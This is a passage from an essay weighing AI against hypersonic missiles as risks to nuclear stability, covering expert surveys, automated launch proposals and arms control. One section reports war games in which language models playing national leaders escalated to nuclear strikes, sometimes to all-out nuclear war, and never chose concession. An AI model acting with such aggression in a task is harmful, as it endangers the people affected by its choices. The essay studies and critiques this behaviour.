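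where v is its speed and t is the time between the last sighting and the missile's arrival. At 40 km/h, a launcher could be anywhere in about 560 km² after 20 minutes, but only in about 140 km² after 10. Halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter, whether the saving comes from faster image analysis or a faster missile. Here AI and hypersonic missiles could reinforce each other.

The attacker would have to do this for every launcher at nearly the same moment, while the defender was trying to hide them. Horowitz thinks this makes such an attack risky enough to make most attackers hesitate. Submarines are even harder to track. Small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate through water, and watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors.

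SIPRI's paper similarly concludes that large, varied arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term. Smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Fear of exposure can affect policy even before the technology works. The paper suggests that worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

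Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to attack Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, the kind of attack that people worried about entanglement fear most. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, though its 2024 deterrence policy lists drones among the threats that could justify using them. The attacks left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact, so its response is only weak evidence of how a state with a small arsenal would react.

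### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some of the most widely reported evidence comes from games in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models, or two copies of the same model, led fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

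On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The models chose from a scale of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps further up the scale, and only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

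Press coverage focused on a figure of 95%, which is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side took at least one action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Two of the options above that level are threats, so the figure may overstate how many games included an actual nuclear strike. The paper also reports that both sides used nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a lower level.

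The rules help explain why the models escalated so often. Aggression won territory, civilian deaths did not affect the score, and threats against cities had limited effect until one side used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. But the rules don't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal.

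Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which a losing position became final. It didn't reduce the time the model had for each decision, so the result doesn't show that short decision time leads to escalation. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

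In an earlier study, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models went through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, and all five were prone to sudden escalation. Payne cites another study, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. This difference is a reason not to treat models as stand-ins for human leaders. Payne's games tested three models, since replaced by newer ones, under one set of rules, and the results can't show what a president would do with millions of real lives at stake.

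Peter W. Singer, who writes on war and technology, replied to this kind of research in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He sees more danger in arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that operate at machine speed.

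The argument about delegation is persuasive, but AI advice can influence leaders even when they make the decision themselves. If models summarise the intelligence and rank the options, they help form the judgement that Singer expects leaders to trust. Payne's results would matter most in that case.

Singer's main example of machine speed is the hypersonic glider. Singer says it uses AI-enabled guidance and cuts the time for a decision to less than ten minutes, and therefore wants governments to regulate hypersonic missiles before worrying about AI that launches nuclear weapons. According to Tracy and Wright's modelling, so short a time is plausible only at regional ranges or for a country without warning satellites.

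### Does short warning push states to automate?

Klare warned in June 2019 that leaders short of time might hand decisions to machines. Two months later, in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons, including hypersonic ones, had left so little time that the American command system might not respond fast enough. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, decide and direct nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance.

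The title refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. By most accounts that Horowitz cites, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would contact the General Staff. If no answer came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Such a system could reduce the pressure on leaders to launch early, because they would know that retaliation would follow even if they died. Lowther and McGiffin, however, wanted a faster response, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

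Their case also depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that hypersonic missiles greatly shorten an attack on the United States. A glider saves only a few minutes over an ordinary ballistic flight, and submarines can already strike sooner. The second is that the United States must respond before the missiles land. Its submarines at sea could retaliate later, so sturdier communications and clear succession plans would address much of the problem without automating the decision. Automation would also remove the person who can ask whether an attack makes political sense. The Soviet officer in 1983 could doubt his computer, but a system with predetermined responses could discount a warning only for reasons its designers had included.

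Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more they trust their ability to launch a second strike. The pressure to automate should therefore be weaker in the United States than in a country like Pakistan or North Korea, which may fear losing its weapons in a first strike. The Pakistani official's account of having 30 seconds to assess an Indian missile shows how strong that pressure could become, even when the missile isn't hypersonic.

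By June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control over nuclear use, according to SIPRI. Horowitz lists China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States among states with such commitments. Russia isn't on that list and is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to operate autonomously. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers adds that Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person must take part in the decision.

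These commitments differ in how much they cover. The 2022 American nuclear policy promised a human role in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, which would include at least some of the work of assessing a warning. The Biden–Xi agreement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could comply with it and still automate most of its early-warning analysis, leaving a human a few minutes to decide based on an assessment that nobody had checked.

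## Which of the two is judged more likely to cause a great-power war?

Ben Garfinkel compared the two technologies in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It released the interview in July 2020, about a year after recording it. Garfinkel doubted that hypersonic missiles were less destabilising than the AI of the next couple of decades would be. But he said he knew "extremely little about hypersonics", and he left the ranking open. He used the comparison to question whether someone who wants to prevent war should work on AI at all, if it is only one of several technologies that could upset relations between great powers.

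Others interested in that question also had little information. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What's the big deal about hypersonic missiles?* mentions that the philosopher Will MacAskill had named hypersonic missile policy as a subject we know very little about.

Garfinkel's concern was that hypersonic missiles could weaken missile defence, not that they would shorten decision time. Whether weaker defences make war more likely depends on what they protect. Weakening a country's defences against nuclear retaliation can calm a crisis, because its adversary can be more confident of being able to retaliate after a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 partly for this reason. But weakening the defences of ships and air bases gives an advantage to whoever fires first. The effect Garfinkel described is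 therefore more worrying in a war over Taiwan than in an intercontinental nuclear exchange, where Russia already has enough ballistic missiles to overwhelm American defences.

In an interview by Rodriguez, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy discussed whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by improving a state's missile defences so much that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. If that happened, hypersonic gliders that got through the defences would help restore deterrence.

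AI has also advanced much further since 2019 than hypersonic missiles have. In mid-2019 one of the best language models, GPT-2, could write a few coherent paragraphs. By 2026 language models were playing both sides of simulated nuclear crises, and Maven was speeding up American targeting in a real war. Meanwhile, Russia and the United States have put only a few gliders into service. Garfinkel was considering AI up to about 2040, and most of that period is still to come. AI's progress makes it harder to assume that its effect will be modest, but doesn't show that it will be bad, since better AI could also reduce false alarms.

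### Two surveys of experts

In two later surveys, specialists scored how both technologies affect stability. The surveys did not cover how likely each was to cause a war, so the results bear on the question only indirectly.

*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) asked 30 experts about the effects of twelve technologies up to 2040. The study, published by a peace research institute in Hamburg, covered arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles such as sparing civilians. The questions on stability focused on the United States' nuclear relationships with Russia and with China. For most effects, experts rated from 0 to 5 how much a technology could help and, separately, how much it could harm.

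The four technologies with the worst scores for crisis stability were hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and AI for information warfare, which includes deepfakes. The survey split AI into four uses, and the experts expected one of them, command and intelligence, to strengthen crisis stability on balance. They thought a clearer picture of events could prevent accidental escalation.

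The ranking was different for arms racing, where anti-satellite weapons and every use of AI except command and intelligence scored worst. In this survey, whether AI is worse than hypersonic missiles therefore depends on how the AI is used and which risk is considered. Deepfakes were rated about as worrying as missiles in a crisis, software that sorts intelligence was rated mildly reassuring, and most military AI was rated worse than missiles for arms racing.

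Favaro and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the technologies by their scores. It put AI for information warfare with hypersonic, directed-energy and anti-satellite weapons, and the other three uses of AI in a separate group. The grouping is tentative because it is based on only twelve technologies, with 48 scores for each. But it suggests that AI for information warfare may be more similar in its effects to hypersonic weapons than to other uses of AI.

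The experts' comments help explain the bad crisis score for hypersonic weapons. They thought the weapons were well suited to destroying nuclear command and control deep inside a country, and that a defender might misjudge the target or the warhead. They also feared that short warning would push leaders to fire their own weapons before they lost them. Yet some doubted that hypersonic missiles were faster than ballistic ones, and noted that they could not match a submarine-launched missile on a depressed trajectory. The flight modelling supports those doubts, so part of the score probably rests on a weak argument. The threat to command and control remains, because it depends more on accuracy and evading defences than on speed.

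The good score for AI in command and intelligence is also fragile, because its helpful and harmful scores were close together. It was the most neutral of the twelve technologies. The experts who hoped for better information also worried about false data, over-reliance on machines and less time for decisions, and a modest change in how they weighed these dangers could have reversed the result.

All 30 experts worked in Western Europe or North America, and the researchers found them through existing professional networks. They answered in the autumn of 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and about a year before the release of ChatGPT. The timing is a bigger problem for the AI scores because AI has changed more since then. Favaro and colleagues also cite a review of technology forecasts made in the 1990s. The review found that forecasters did better with technologies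 that have physical effects than with those that gather and process information. If that still holds, the survey is a better guide to missiles than to AI.

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, surveyed 25 specialists for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. This panel was more varied, with members from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each of five technologies affects strategic stability through eight military tasks. The table gives the share who chose 4 or 5.

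| Military task | Hypersonic missiles | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence** | | |
| First strike on nuclear forces | 68% | 24% |
| Surprise attack without warning | 56% | 19% |
| **Disrupting command** | | |
| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis of attacks | 16% | 66% |
| Deceiving an enemy's sensors | 4% | 52% |
| Disrupting communications | 24% | 42% |
| **Defence** | | |
| Delegating the authority to launch | 0% | 42% |
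| Concealing forces | 4% | 28% |
| Protecting forces | 20% | 19% |

AI scored higher than hypersonic missiles on five of the eight tasks and averaged 36.5% across all eight, compared with 24% for hypersonic missiles, although the 68% on its own makes hypersonic missiles look like the greater danger. The average gives every task equal weight, which is hard to defend when the tasks range from hiding a launcher, which kills nobody, to a first strike on nuclear forces, which could kill millions. If offence gets more than about 43% of the total weight and the other two groups of tasks split the rest equally, hypersonic missiles rank higher. The ranking therefore depends on how much someone fears a deliberate first strike compared with confusion in the command system.

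These scores measure the size of an impact, not its direction. An expert who thought AI would help a country hide its missiles, and so protect its ability to retaliate, could have given it a 5 for concealment. The sample is also small. Judging by the percentages, only 21 of the 25 experts seem to have scored AI. If so, 68% against 24% means 17 people against 5.

Ellison and colleagues explain the high first-strike score partly by arguing that gliders can evade or reduce early detection by warning satellites. This is doubtful, because those satellites detect the rocket's launch whatever it carries. Their other reasons, that gliders can manoeuvre and are hard to intercept, are more convincing.

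They rate AI's role in a first strike as a supporting one so far, and argue that fear of it exceeds the evidence. In several closed meetings, senior American officials working on defence and export controls could not name any Chinese military AI programme behind their concerns about stability.

The experts worried most about military space technology, ahead of both hypersonic missiles and AI. Anti-satellite weapons had the worst overall result in the Hamburg survey, and space capabilities scored highest on four of the eight tasks in the Hague survey. Someone trying to prevent war who considers only AI and hypersonic missiles may therefore overlook a greater risk.

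### From technology to war

Chyba's 2020 essay offered a framework for working out how a technology would lead to war, which survey scores don't show. The framework is based on how fast the technology advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defence, and whether it directly affects decisions in a crisis.

The spread of AI looks more troubling than the spread of hypersonic missiles. A glider needs a large rocket, heat-resistant materials and expensive flight tests, while civilian companies develop much of the AI that armed forces use, and anyone with the software can copy it cheaply. AI also affects crisis decisions more broadly, because it can change what a leader believes, for better or worse, as well as how long the leader has to decide. The effects on deterrence and defence are the hardest to compare, because they depend on whether AI ends up better at finding nuclear forces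 or at helping to hide and protect them.

In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies* (2025), Krause, Peh and Warren call Chyba's framework useful but want broader mechanisms that apply to arms races, crises and wars alike. They propose asking instead whether a technology changes states' real or perceived advantages, how much uncertainty it creates, and how it affects communication between states.

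They find that Russia's hypersonic missiles add little to its ability to destroy American nuclear forces or the system that commands them. The missiles may help Russia get past missile defences or attack ships, but their poor performance in Ukraine has probably lowered Russia's confidence in them. China's hypersonic missiles are also poorly suited to a nuclear first strike. They matter more in a regional war, because they could weaken the defences that protect American allies in the Pacific and make escalation harder to manage.

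The results for AI are more mixed. Russia is developing military AI slowly, though it has had some success with AI-enabled electronic warfare, which could help it target satellites. AI could also make Russia's nuclear forces less vulnerable by improving its air defences and early warning. Many of China's AI projects are still aspirations, and Chinese analysts worry that AI could undermine their country's second-strike capability.

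The damage to communication that Krause and colleagues describe comes mainly from AI. Deepfakes could make a government doubt a genuine message from its opponent, just when a telephone call might have stopped an escalation. Automated systems might also favour striking first more often than people do if they are less averse to risk. These are possible routes to war, but the study doesn't estimate how likely they are.

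Krause and colleagues' findings conflict with the Hague survey, in which most experts tied hypersonic missiles to a first strike. Part of the difference may come from which country's missiles the experts had in mind. Krause and colleagues consider only Russian and Chinese missiles, which would face a large American arsenal with submarines at sea. Accurate American gliders aimed at China's smaller arsenal could worry Beijing more. The Hague survey didn't separate the two cases.

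Technology may also matter less than either survey implies. Krause and colleagues cite the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who argues that new technologies are only sometimes necessary for escalation during a war, and hardly ever enough to cause it. They also cite Marina Favaro and Heather Williams, who think the danger comes before a war, when a new weapon makes leaders too confident of winning. By this account, a technology that leaders overrate could be more dangerous than one that works. Their example is Russia, whose belief in its military advantage contributed to its decision to invade Ukraine in 2022. The advantage turned out to be much smaller than Russia thought.

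### Does it matter who has the technology?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argued in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) that such analyses pay too little attention to politics. In his view, the effect of a new weapon depends on which state gains from it. A state that wants to change the international order by force, such as Russia or China, may attack if technology gives it an advantage. If the United States and its allies gain the advantage instead, it should deter an attack and help keep the peace.

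When Kroenig wrote, Russia and China had deployed hypersonic gliders and the United States had none, while the United States led in much of AI. His reasoning would therefore have implied that hypersonic missiles were more dangerous. That ranking is less clear now that the US Army has Dark Eagle and China has invested heavily in AI, and it could change again even if what the technologies do stays the same.

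Some of the evidence fits his argument. Russia invaded Ukraine because it wrongly thought it had an advantage. The Hamburg experts also said that the effect of AI for command and intelligence on a crisis depends largely on who has it. But their view is weak support because the panel was entirely Western. Favaro and colleagues warn that many of the benefits the experts expected were gains in strength for the United States and its allies. Chinese or Russian experts might have described the same changes as threats.

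Kroenig's argument is weaker for wars that start from fear. A Chinese leader who believes that American AI can find China's mobile launchers has a reason to fire them early, even if Washington only wants to deter an attack. Conversely, if AI makes Russia's nuclear forces harder to destroy, as Krause and colleagues think possible, Russia gains an advantage but a crisis may become safer.

The war on Iran is also a problem for Kroenig's theory, since the United States and Israel started it with the help of AI targeting. It shows that a state Kroenig would count on to keep the peace can use a technological edge to start a war. Iran is not a great power, however, so the case doesn't show how the United States would behave towards Russia or China. Kroenig's argument works best for a war that one side chooses because it expects to win, but much of the worry about hypersonic missiles and AI concerns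 wars that neither side wants.

### Counting missiles and checking software

Governments have much better tools for limiting missiles than for limiting AI. A glider needs a rocket, a launcher and a base, all of which satellites can photograph. Flight tests are also hard to hide, so other states could check whether a country was obeying a test ban. Such a ban would slow the development of new designs, because few commanders would rely on a glider that had never flown.

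Hypersonic missiles are still hard to control. The Hamburg experts pointed out that armed forces can launch them from many kinds of vehicle and fit some of them with either nuclear or conventional warheads. An inspector can count the missiles at a base, but the owner may change the warheads the next day. Some of the experts thought that states would negotiate once each was vulnerable to the other's missiles, while others thought the race to build them was already destroying the trust that negotiations depend on.

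New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, showed that inspection could work for some of these weapons. Russia let American inspectors see Avangard in 2019 and accepted that the missiles carrying it counted towards the treaty's limits. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments signed no agreement before the deadline. The expiry ended the legal cap on missiles carrying Avangard and the American right to inspect them. Most hypersonic missiles were never under the treaty, because it did not cover regional weapons such as Tsirkon and Dark Eagle, and China was not a party.

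AI has never had a comparable treaty. Chyba thought verified limits were technically possible for some new weapons, but doubted they could work for technologies that improve many systems at once, such as AI. An inspector can see a drone but can't tell by looking whether a person or a program will choose its target. Even if a government let inspectors read the code, it could install a different version after they left. It would also have a good reason to refuse, because an enemy could learn from the code how to deceive the system.

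Voluntary agreements have had limited reach. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a plan for the responsible military use of AI, but China did not. Ellison and colleagues suggest that European states limit their own use of AI in decisions about force, as a signal to Beijing, though Beijing would have to take much of that on trust. Their more modest advice on hypersonic missiles is that governments explain what the missiles are for, so that rivals don't assume those governments are preparing a first strike.

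Another option is to restrict what a military may attack, whatever technology it uses. Ellison and colleagues favour pledges not to interfere with the satellites that warn of nuclear attack, with ways to check compliance. A country would often notice if someone blinded or destroyed its satellites, and it would not need to know whether AI had planned the attack. Cyberattacks and brief jamming would be harder to trace.

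AI might also make it easier to verify limits on missiles, for example by searching satellite images for new launchers. But one of the Hamburg experts thought that governments that can learn this much about their rivals without a treaty may see less need to negotiate one.
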